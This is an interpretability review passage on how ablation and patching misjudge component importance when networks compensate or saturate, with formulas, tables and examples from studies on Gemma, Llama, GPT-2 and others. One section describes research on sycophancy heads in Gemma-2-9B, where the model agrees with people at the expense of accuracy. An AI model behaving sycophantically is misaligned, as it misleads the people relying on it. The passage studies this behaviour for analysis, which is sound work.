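In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe an attention head that gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating the score for either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other one, and the output is still 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. The earlier components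 that produced the first two scores will therefore look unimportant if a researcher tests them one at a time.

In the terms used for the toy networks, this is a mixed case. The second position is a parallel detector because it already supplies half of the output in the intact model, but its contribution also grows, and it supplies all of the output after the ablation. The softmax can compensate in the same layer because it acts within one head, between the scores and the head's output.

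The problem extends to methods that estimate importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to an infinitesimal change instead of a full ablation. Edin and colleagues derive the gradient of an output *z* with respect to one score:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here *a*<sub>j</sub> is the score at position *j*, *s*<sub>j</sub> is the resulting weight, and *g*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly *z* depends on that weight. If two heavily weighted positions carry the same information, *g*<sub>j</sub> − *g*<sub>k</sub> is close to zero, and every other term is multiplied by a very small weight. So the gradient is nearly zero even though the two positions together determine the output.

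Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They selected important attention weights where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of *g*. Every input contained some, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the selected cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Because the counts depend on thresholds chosen to give a countable set, they show that the phenomenon is common but not what share of attention it affects.

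### The dose scale

Weakened suppression, rescaling and redistributed attention all come from parts that are active in the intact model. The attention layer that contributes more in the Hydra effect looks more like a backup that switches on. Rushing and Nanda suggested that each layer may refine a draft answer in the residual stream, and that a head which has done a task also writes a signal that the task is complete. Without that head, the signal would be missing, and a later head capable of the task would do it instead. As preliminary evidence, they added a head's own output to its input and found that some heads then wrote less, in proportion to the amount added.

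They concluded, however, that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. Compensation for the same head ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole direct effect on others. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between that effect and the loss from ablation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the compensating component already opposes the ablated signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. The paper also argues that earlier experiments could not have shown whether compensation is a sudden switch or a steady, proportional response, because a deletion gives only two measurements of the compensating component, one before and one after, and both explanations fit two points.

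Their alternative is to remove the signal by degrees. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether factual statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry between 52.7% and 56.6% of the verdict. They then set a core neuron to a chosen value *v* and expressed that value as a dose:

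$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

In this formula, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two paired statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the model intact. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the activation it would have on the other statement.

To see why the scale matters, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2, which removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to delete.

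| Replacement value | Dose |
|---|---|
| Activation on the paired opposite statement | −1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 0 |
| Zero | 2*m*/Δ, which is 0 only if the midpoint happens to be 0 |
| Mean over a balanced set of statements | About 0 on average, but sometimes far from 0 for a single pair |
| Resample from the same task | Near +1 if the donor statement has the same truth value, near −1 if it has the opposite one |
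| Resample from unrelated text | Depends on the neuron's average there; if that is near 0, like zero ablation with added noise |

Mean ablation can give an extreme dose when a pair's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. If the activations are 2.6 and 2.4 and the overall mean is 2, mean ablation on the first statement gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. Resampling from the same task is equally likely to leave the signal alone or invert it, which may explain some of the variation that earlier studies reported between individual replacements.

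### Opposition that was there all along

For each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it takes on the paired statement, with that statement's core dosed to match, and recorded how much of the logit margin for the right answer disappeared. A positive result means that the component supports the verdict and a negative one means that it opposes it. The results roughly followed a straight line:

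$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. The component is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it counteracts the core's effect, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

One counterweight in Mistral shows how this can look like repair. Its "own" term and its γ are both about −0.4, so it lowers the margin by about 0.8 in the intact model and by about 0.4 when the core's signal is removed. A researcher running a deletion experiment would measure a gain of 0.4 after the ablation and describe the neuron as compensating, although it opposed the right answer throughout. At a dose of −1, the core pushes for the wrong answer, so a counterweight can also support the right one. A Gemma neuron did this, restoring 17% of the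 lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that the core could influence. Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions within attention heads or MLP layers. They used the models' weights to choose directions whose outputs raise or lower words such as "true" or "wrong". They counted a direction as fitting the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, and 68 of the 81 did, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The points did not have to lie close to the line, so these 68 directions depend on the core but may not all respond linearly.

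Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity by fitting each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then running the models at +½ and −½ without refitting. The lines explained 65% (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama) of the variance in the new measurements, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range. However, the new doses lie between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve through the original three points predicted the new measurements better than the line did. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows a smooth response that a line approximates, but not that a line describes it better than other smooth curves.

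They also found that the strength of the coupling is partly visible in the weights. The better a direction's input weights aligned with the core's output, the larger its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation. But the alignment doesn't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the direction's effect in the intact model as with the slope.

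Rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, because Ahmad's team replaced the core's signal with an opposing one instead of deleting it, so there was no particular reason to expect the stream to shrink.

### What a switch would look like

If a component switches on only when the core's signal drops below some level, its contribution would stay flat as the dose falls from +1, then rise once the signal passed that level. An abrupt switch would be obvious on a plot of contribution against dose. For example, if a component contributed 0 down to a dose of 0 and its full amount at −½ and below, a line fitted to the measurements at +1, 0 and −1 would miss the measurement at −½ by about 40% of the range.

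A gradual switch is harder to exclude. A component might contribute nothing until the core's signal is gone at 0, then rise steadily to its full amount at −1. The fitted line would miss both half doses by only about 8% of the range, which is no worse than the median error Ahmad and colleagues report, so the test at the half doses can't rule out this shape for every direction. The Mistral neuron is a clearer case because its line accounts for 98% of the variance, whereas with such a gradual switch the line would account for about 75%.

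A backup component can also respond linearly and still be dormant in the intact model. The reactive toy network, in which *B* = *X*(1 − *A*), follows the law exactly, with "own" equal to ½ and γ equal to −½. The two terms cancel at a dose of +1, so *B* contributes nothing in the intact model and gradually more as *A* weakens, with no threshold. To tell whether a component is dormant, we therefore have to check the value of its line at +1 as well as its shape.

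In one comparison, Ahmad and colleagues classed eight of 14 Llama directions as having roughly no effect in the intact model, and most of those eight gained influence as the researchers weakened the core. Their contributions are typically a few thousandths of a logit, so they hardly affect the verdict. Still, these directions don't fit the general claim that compensating components already oppose the core's verdict, unless "oppose" refers only to the slope.

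The evidence has other limits. It comes mainly from one true/false task, measured at a single token, and from directions selected for having recognisable vocabulary, though Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads in the IOI circuit. The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond that range most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines past full inversion. Many ordinary zero ablations fall outside this range, so the law can't predict how much compensation they will produce. Ahmad and colleagues also say they have not ruled out components whose coupling to the core is near zero in the intact model and which activate only under ablation.

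If a later component contributes more after an ablation, that is not by itself evidence that anything switched on. This also applies to the attention layer in the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation grew roughly in proportion to the ablated layer's direct effect across prompts, as a fixed coupling would produce, but they did not vary the strength of the ablation on a single prompt.

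### Lost content or a large disturbance

Every ablation disturbs the network as well as removing information, and a later component might respond to the disturbance itself. Kousar and Zia tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026). MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence of image patches step by step. Mean-ablating a block changes its output by some vector. As a control, Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of that vector and added the result at the same place, which made a change of the same size that was unrelated to what the block had computed.

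For single blocks, the control lowered accuracy by almost the same amount as the real ablation. On 50,000 images, ablating one block of the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The average difference between ablation and control was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. The test did detect lost content in DeiT-Small, a classifier built only from attention, where the real ablation of a single layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control.

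Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block separately. Part of the extra loss could arise because the separate disturbances point in similar directions and add up, so Kousar and Zia used a stricter control that applied the same shuffle to all the blocks within a stage of the network. The control lowered performance by 7.8 points, about two and a half times the sum of its single-block losses. Across three model sizes and both types of block, the loss from real group ablations was 3.67 to 8.44 times the sum of the separate losses, compared with 1.39 to 2.52 times for the stricter control. The extra loss in the real ablations therefore depends on what the blocks compute.

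This was much less clear for pairs. For the four pairs of attention blocks that interacted most strongly, the stricter control reproduced most of the extra damage, and only one pair's ablation did significantly more damage than its control. Ablating two components together can therefore seem to show redundancy when any two disturbances of the same size and alignment would produce much of the interaction.

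Kousar and Zia describe the group result as content-dependent compensation, but they measured the classifier's predictions, not how each remaining block's contribution changed. Parallel blocks that feed a saturated component would produce the same pattern as blocks that respond to one another's removal. Accuracy can also act like a saturated component, because it changes only when a different class scores highest.

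## Parallel detectors in trained models

To establish that components such as MambaVision's blocks are parallel detectors, a researcher must show that one upstream signal drives them all and that each keeps the same output when the others are ablated. The architecture sometimes guarantees that independence. Mueller describes the *n* neurons of an MLP layer as *n* simultaneous causes, some of which probably have similar effects. They all receive the same input, and ablating one cannot change the others' outputs.

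Parallel components don't always mask each other's effects. Suppose 1,000 components each contribute 0.001, and a downstream component sums them to produce an output of 1. Ablating any one lowers the output by 0.1%, which most experiments would record as no effect, and ablating all of them lowers it to 0. The interaction is zero because the effect of ablating them all equals the sum of the individual effects. So when a group matters but no single member seems to, the reason may be saturation, reactive compensation or a large number of small contributions. Papers often call all three "redundancy".

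### A concept vector as the shared cause

In ordinary text, a researcher has to infer which upstream signal drives a component. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, supplied the signal themselves. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, and used this procedure:

1. Record the residual stream at layer 37 on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average over 100 unrelated words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
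2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on half the trials, then ask whether it detects one.
3. Add four times the concept vector to the residual stream at layer 37 while the model handles the question.
4. Have another language model judge whether the answer reports an injected thought.

Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought on about 38% of trials with an injection and on none of the trials without one. The rate on trials with an injection was 90% or higher for 55 concepts and zero for 63.

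The text is the same with and without the injection, so the injected vector is a known cause shared by every later component that changes. In patching terms, the run with the injection is the clean run because it shows the behaviour, and the run without it is the corrupted run.

More than one detector seems to respond to the injected vector. A component that responds in proportion to a single direction can react to a vector or to its opposite, but not to both. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually reported, injected the difference between their vectors, and then injected the negative of that difference. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, both versions led the model to report a thought. For pairs of concepts that it seldom reported, the figure was 3.2%.

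### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to trace the answer to two groups of features. Transcoders approximate each MLP layer with a much wider one (here about 262,000 units) in which few units are active at once. Each unit, or feature, reads one direction in the residual stream and writes along another.

The "gate" features support the answer "No". To find them, the researchers ranked features by how strongly their direct contribution favoured "No" over "Yes" and took the top 200. Many are most active when no vector is injected and become less active when the researchers inject a vector of either sign. They are in layers 45 to 61.

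The "evidence carrier" features are mostly in earlier layers, most commonly layer 38, just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates by writing against the directions that the gates read. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to general properties of text, such as interjections. When enough of this activity reaches the gates, they stop supporting "No" and the model can answer "Yes".

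Macar and colleagues ablated a feature by setting it to its value in the run without an injection, which is noising. For a gate, this raises the activation that the injection had lowered. Zero ablation would lower it further and would probably make "Yes" more likely, so the choice of replacement value could change even the direction of the result. For denoising, they asked the question without an injection and set the features to their values from the injected run. Each result covers 100 concepts with ten trials each.

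| | Gates | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | Up to 200 | About 441,000 |
| Noising: rate of reported thoughts | 39.5% → 10.1% | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Denoising: highest rate of reported thoughts | 25.1% | About 10.5% |
| Noising: rate of naming the concept after a forced "Yes" | 57.7% → 46.2% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Two hundred gates have a larger effect on the answer than 441,000 carriers, with an average loss of 0.15 percentage points per gate and 0.00006 per carrier. Different concepts activate different carriers, so the carriers active for any one concept must contribute more than this average. But with 1,000 trials, the smallest change the experiment can register is 0.1 percentage points, more than a thousand times the average carrier's share. Testing one carrier would almost certainly detect no effect, even if the carriers' contributions simply added up.

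### Whether the carriers hide one another

Macar and colleagues describe the carriers as a collective, redundant representation. The gradual decline under ablation supports "collective" but doesn't establish "redundant", because many small additive contributions would produce the same decline. To show that carriers can make up for one another's loss, the researchers would have to split them randomly into two halves, ablate each half separately, and check whether ablating both halves together causes a larger drop than the two separate drops combined.

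The denoising result does count against the idea that each carrier is sufficient. Restoring all 441,000 carriers produced a reported thought on only about a tenth of trials, so it is very unlikely that any one of them could do it alone. (Both interventions act only at the last position of the prompt, so they miss any part of the signal that reaches the answer from elsewhere.)

Measurements of the top-ranked gate also suggest that it is not saturated. In the injected run, its activation was roughly 1,700 to 2,300 for six example concepts, and ablating all the carriers raised it to between 3,800 and 5,950. Ablating only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially. If a few carriers were enough to hold the gate at its lowest value, the remaining 95% should have kept it close to that value. The final choice between "Yes" and "No" may still saturate, because a gate's activation can change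 a lot without changing the answer.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues split each injected vector into its component along the direction that separates often-reported from seldom-reported concepts, and the remainder. For the often-reported concepts, the model reported a thought on 66.1% of trials. Replacing the component along that direction with one from a seldom-reported concept lowered the rate to 39.0%, and replacing the remainder lowered it to 44.4%. If either part had been enough on its own, neither replacement would have lowered the rate much. The reverse swaps raised the rate for seldom-reported concepts from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%. Both parts therefore contribute, and neither makes up for the loss of the other.

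It is less clear whether carriers respond to one another's removal. Carriers within layer 38 can't affect each other, but their output can reach carriers in later layers. Macar and colleagues recorded the gates and the answers after ablating carriers, but not the activations of the remaining carriers. If later carriers became more active, the ablation would understate what the earlier ones contribute. One could test this by ablating the layer 38 carriers, leaving the injection in place, and comparing the later carriers' activations with their values in the clean run.

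The study also found features that respond to the shared cause, the injection, but do not affect the answer. They are among the 200 features whose direct contributions most favour "Yes", several of which respond to emphatic turns in informal text. Ablating all 200 did not meaningfully change how often the model reported a thought, and denoising them produced almost no reports. A researcher who relied on co-activation and direct logit attribution would have counted these features as parallel detectors of the injection.

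These results are the clearest evidence here of many components responding to one signal, because the experimenters control the signal. Each carrier contributes a small share, and none is sufficient alone. But Macar and colleagues call the setting highly artificial, and it is uncertain whether a concept that arises from ordinary text would spread over as many features.

### Removing a direction instead of a unit

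When many units write the same information, a researcher can remove the information from all of them at once. Let unit *i* in a layer have activation *a*<sub>i</sub> and write along the vector *w*<sub>i</sub>, so that the layer's output is *h* = Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub>. If *d* is a vector of length 1 that represents the information, then ablating the direction means computing

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d, \qquad\text{where}\qquad h\cdot d = \sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot d).$$

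Ablating one unit removes one term of the sum and everything else the unit writes, while ablating the direction removes the whole sum and leaves the rest of each unit's output in place. Ablating the direction requires knowing *d*, but not which units are involved.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two methods in a custom language model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. A quarter of each feed-forward (MLP) layer's budget went to units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two values between 0 and 1. One such unit in the first layer distinguishes function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it, or reversing its B value, changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). But removing the direction that marks this distinction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as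 much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that training spreads each feature over many units and that researchers who ablate units will understate its importance. The first conclusion seems right, but the size of the understatement is unclear. The unit's effect is measured in nats and the direction's effect is given as a multiple of a random direction's, so the two cannot be compared directly. A random direction is also a weak control, since it probably carries little of what the layer computes.

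Units in the same layer can't react to one another, so the single unit's tiny effect must come from its small share of the total contribution, from saturation, or from a response in later layers. To distinguish these explanations, one would remove each unit's contribution along *d* separately and compare the sum of the losses with the loss from removing *d*. If the two were roughly equal, small shares would explain the effect. If removing *d* caused a larger loss, one would repeat the experiment with later layers frozen to see whether they had been compensating.

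Oskin compared separate and joint removal of the blocks of logical units in different layers. Removing the first layer's block raised the loss by 2.23 nats, and most of the deeper blocks had little effect when removed alone. The single-block increases summed to about 3.5 nats, but removing all the blocks together raised the loss by 5.16, so about a third of the joint increase was interaction. Because the blocks are in different layers, a later block could have changed its output when an earlier one was removed, but the experiment did not record whether any did. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats. Without the single-layer results for that control, it is hard to tell how much of the interaction would follow from any disturbance of this size.

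### Redundancy that the measuring tool creates

Features from transcoders and sparse autoencoders are not parts of the original network. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. If the autoencoder divides one signal among several features, the network will appear to have several detectors when it has only one.

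Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why training allows what they call feature sharding, in which two features have nearly the same decoder vector but different encoders. The training objective doesn't directly penalise this. If the two features are active on different inputs, the number of active features per input stays low, and keeping both may even reduce a penalty on features that are never active. The objective does discourage two features with the same encoder vector, because they are always active together and the autoencoder could merge them to get the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty for active features.

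The worked example is a pair of features from an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One is active around "the", and the other around possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder vectors 0.21. In the sample, the first feature was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times.

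Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each feature's decoder vector to the model on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The two additions raised the logit of the token "aim" by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, and across prompts the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. So each feature can produce nearly the same effect without the other. But they are seldom active together, so neither usually hides the effect of ablating the other. Where only one is active, ablating it removes what the pair contributes.

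Ablating one feature can still understate the importance of the shared direction when a researcher averages the effect over a dataset. At least one of the two features was active at 366 positions in the sample, and the possessive feature was active at 57 of them. If every activation mattered equally, ablating the possessive feature would affect only 16% of the positions that ablating the shared direction would affect.

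Only some near-duplicates divide their inputs this way. In Zhang and Wang's wider analysis of pairs with similar decoder vectors, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions fell largely within the other's. The features in these overlapping pairs could mask each other if a later component saturates. A researcher could test this by ablating each feature alone and then both together, using only the positions where both are active. Near-duplicates were also more common among the features that account for most of the activation, which are the ones researchers are most likely to study.

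The 441,000 evidence carriers in Gemma could correspond to far fewer distinct signals in the model. Zhang and Wang tested autoencoders, not transcoders, but a transcoder's dictionary might split one signal across several features in the same way. The joint ablation result would still stand, because it doesn't depend on how many features share a direction.

### Fifteen features for different names

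High accuracy after a joint ablation is weak evidence of redundancy if the ablated features are not active on the same inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using prompts built from 16 names. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the layer 9 residual stream at the last position of the prompt. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name.

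Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and barely affected other prompts. Munigety then ablated up to fifteen features together. The average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

The top ten features, however, belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one correct name. Ablating all ten therefore removes about one relevant feature from ten-sixteenths of the prompts and none from the rest. If the features do not interact at all, the expected average loss is

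$$\frac{10}{16}\times 0.67 \approx 0.42,$$

and the measured loss was 0.39. The joint experiment is close to an average of the single ones, so it provides no sign that the features hide one another. Nor are they parallel detectors of one signal, since each responds to a different name.

Accuracy was 98.4% after the first ablation and did not fall further as Munigety removed the other fourteen features. This makes the result look more striking than it is, because a drop of 0.67 from an average of 3.71 rarely changes which name scores highest.

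The model may well have other routes to the answer. On average, 87 features are active on each prompt, and the fifteen selected ones account for only 31% of the variance in the activations. Later attention heads can also copy the name directly from where it appears in the text. A researcher could test for redundancy by ablating the features that support "Mary", both one at a time and all together, on prompts whose answer is "Mary", and recording the output of the later heads each time. This would show whether the remaining margin comes from other features that were already contributing or from heads that respond to the ablation.

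Munigety also found that a feature's activity is a poor indicator of how much the model depends on it. When the prompts used a different sentence pattern, the ten features still detected the names and remained nearly as active as before, but the average loss from ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report that some attention heads can substitute for one another, but their measurements are evidence against masking. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B. The model played characters who agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations involving social pressure. The researchers zero-ablated heads and measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities as KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities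 stay the same.

For the warm character, ablating heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together gave a divergence of 0.004, while the divergences from ablating each head separately summed to 0.019. Jain and colleagues call this pair strongly redundant and describe the heads as mutually substitutable backups, but their result is the opposite of what backups would produce. If either head could replace the other, ablating one would do little and ablating both would do a lot. Neither head could have reacted to the other's removal anyway, because they are in the same layer.

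KL divergence needs care here because it doesn't add up even when the underlying effects do. For small changes it is about half the variance of the logit changes δ, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the logit changes from two ablations simply add, then

$$\frac{KL_{\text{joint}}}{KL_1+KL_2}\;\approx\;1+\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta_1,\delta_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\delta_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\delta_2)}.$$

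The ratio is 2 if both heads change the logits in exactly the same way, 1 if their changes are unrelated, and less than 1 if their changes oppose each other. Two heads that mask each other would give a ratio well above 2. For example, if each ablation alone changes the logits by 0.1 and the two together change them by 1, the ratio is 50.

The ratio for heads 10 and 11 is about 0.2, most likely because they partly cancel each other. Ablating both disturbs the output less than ablating head 11 alone, which gave a divergence of 0.011. Three other pairs had ratios between 1.4 and 1.7. Jain and colleagues call these synergistic, but heads that add similar contributions would produce the same values. A signed measure, such as the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, would distinguish heads that cancel each other from heads that contribute in the same direction.

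Another result from the same study looks more like overdetermination. Jain and colleagues found the directions in layer 18 that distinguish each character from a neutral one. Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for the approval-seeking character, but removing 32 such directions from that character's own run scored only 0.0016 on their scale of necessity. An OR gate would produce this pattern, in which a signal is sufficient but not necessary.

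But the two scores are scaled differently. The first compares the result with the full behavioural shift, while a score of 1 on the second means as much damage as zeroing the layer's entire output, which presumably disrupts much more than sycophancy. A removal could therefore undo a good part of the shift and still score near zero. The description of the character also remains in the prompt, where later heads can read it again. Jain and colleagues would need to measure both interventions against the same behavioural shift and check whether later heads write more along these directions after the removal.

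### Components that are active together and each sufficient

In July 2024, Mueller knew of no case in which components of a large language model are active simultaneously and each is sufficient for the same effect. None of the studies described here supplies a complete example, but they show parts of one. Gemma's evidence carriers are active together and share a known cause, but even the whole set is far from sufficient. The two determiner features have nearly the same effect when a researcher activates them, but they are rarely active together on ordinary text.

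The attention scores that Edin and colleagues examined are closer to parallel detectors, because both positions already have weight in the intact model. But the second position's contribution is partly a reaction to the ablation, because the softmax raises its weight after the first position loses its score.

A convincing demonstration would need two components that are active on the same prompt and behave like those in the parallel toy network, where either component is enough by itself and ablating one does not change the other's output. Concept injection is a good setting in which to look for such a pair, because researchers can turn the shared cause on and off and can choose two groups of features from the same layer, which cannot affect each other. Nobody tested for all of these conditions in the experiments described here, so the lack of a clear case does not show that such cases are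 rare.

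## How each kind of redundancy biases importance estimates

Noising and denoising the same component can give different numbers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out what the difference consists of by comparing four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run with the component's corrupted value (noised) and the corrupted run with its clean value (denoised). If *Y* is the output measure in each run, then

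$$NIE = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}, \qquad PIE = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad INT = NIE - PIE.$$

NIE (natural indirect effect) and PIE (pure indirect effect) are terms from causal mediation analysis. "Indirect" here refers to the route from the prompt to the output through the component, so it includes whatever the component writes straight to the output. INT, the interaction, measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

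### The interaction in the toy networks

The table applies these definitions to the two toy networks and the mixed one. In the mixed network, *B* writes 0.3 in the clean run and 0.8 when *A* is removed.

| Network | Component | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | *A* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Parallel | *B* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reactive | *A* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reactive | *B* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
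| Mixed | *A* | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Mixed | *B* | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

*A*'s three scores can't be used to distinguish the parallel network from the reactive one, because they are the same in both. The scores match because both networks compute the same function of *A* and *X*. The parallel output is min(1, *A* + *X*) and the reactive output is *A* + *X*(1 − *A*). Both outputs are 0 when *A* and *X* are both 0, and 1 otherwise.

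The ambiguity remains when the redundancy is partial. *A*'s interaction is *c* − 2 if the parallel network has a cap of *c*, between 1 and 2, and −*r* if a reactive backup restores a fraction *r* of the loss. A cap of 1.3 therefore gives *A* the same estimates as a backup that restores 70% of the loss: an NIE of 0.3, a PIE of 1 and an INT of −0.7. In the mixed network, compensation contributes −0.5 to *A*'s interaction and saturation contributes −0.3, but the total of −0.8 doesn't show how much comes from each.

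*B*'s scores do distinguish the two kinds of redundancy. A parallel *B* has an interaction of −1, while a dormant *B* scores zero on every measure, as an irrelevant component would.

The biases also differ in how they affect the total score. The behaviour changes by 1 between the clean and corrupted runs, but the noising scores for *A* and *B* add up to 0 in both networks. The denoising scores add up to 2 in the parallel network, where each detector gets full credit for the behaviour, and to 1 in the reactive network, where *A* gets all the credit.

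### Why curvature produces the interaction

Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ<sub>B</sub> the change in its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without passing through the component. For a smooth model, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$INT = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives describe curvature, or how much the slope in one direction changes as one moves in another. If the output depends on the stream in a straight line, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction.

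In the parallel network, the curvature comes from the cap, where the slope drops from 1 to 0. The cap has a sharp corner, so the formula applies to a smoothed version of it. The reactive network has no cap. Its output expands to *A* + *X* − *AX*, and the product term has a mixed second derivative of −1. The final step only adds, so the curvature comes entirely from *B*'s rule for responding to *A*.

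An interaction of zero doesn't rule out redundancy. A dormant backup has the same output on both prompts, so δ<sub>M</sub> is zero and so is the interaction, even if the backup would take over completely. The interaction is also zero in the earlier example of a layer that always subtracts half of what a head writes, because the layer's response is linear.

The formula also explains why the choice of prompts matters so much. Patching between two very similar prompts changes both the component and its bypass only a little, which limits the size of the interaction. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

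### How far the two rankings disagree

To see whether this affects conclusions about real models, Vaidvanathan's team ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
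| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32.

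Both IOI results for GPT-2 small cover the same heads. Changing only the corrupted prompt lowers the correlation between the two rankings from 0.919 to 0.509, so their agreement depends as much on the prompts as on redundancy in the model. Part of the disagreement may also be noise, since the correlation covers every head and most heads do very little on a given task, but the top heads change rank too.

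### Name mover L9H9

Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) is one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 pairs of prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Copying L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest PIE of all 144 heads. Replacing its output in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which put it twelfth by NIE. The interaction is −2.281, and the noising effect is about 11% of the denoising effect. A researcher who kept only the ten highest-scoring heads under noising would discard L9H9.

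We can't tell from the interaction whether the missing 2.281 comes from other name movers that were already supplying the answer or from later heads that responded. There is a clue in another name mover, L9H6, whose PIE is 1.085 but whose NIE is −0.473. Replacing its output in the clean run therefore improved the model's performance. Saturation in whatever reads the head's output can hide a loss but can't turn it into a gain, so saturation alone can't explain this result. Something after the head, possibly including the final normalisation, must have more than made up for the change.

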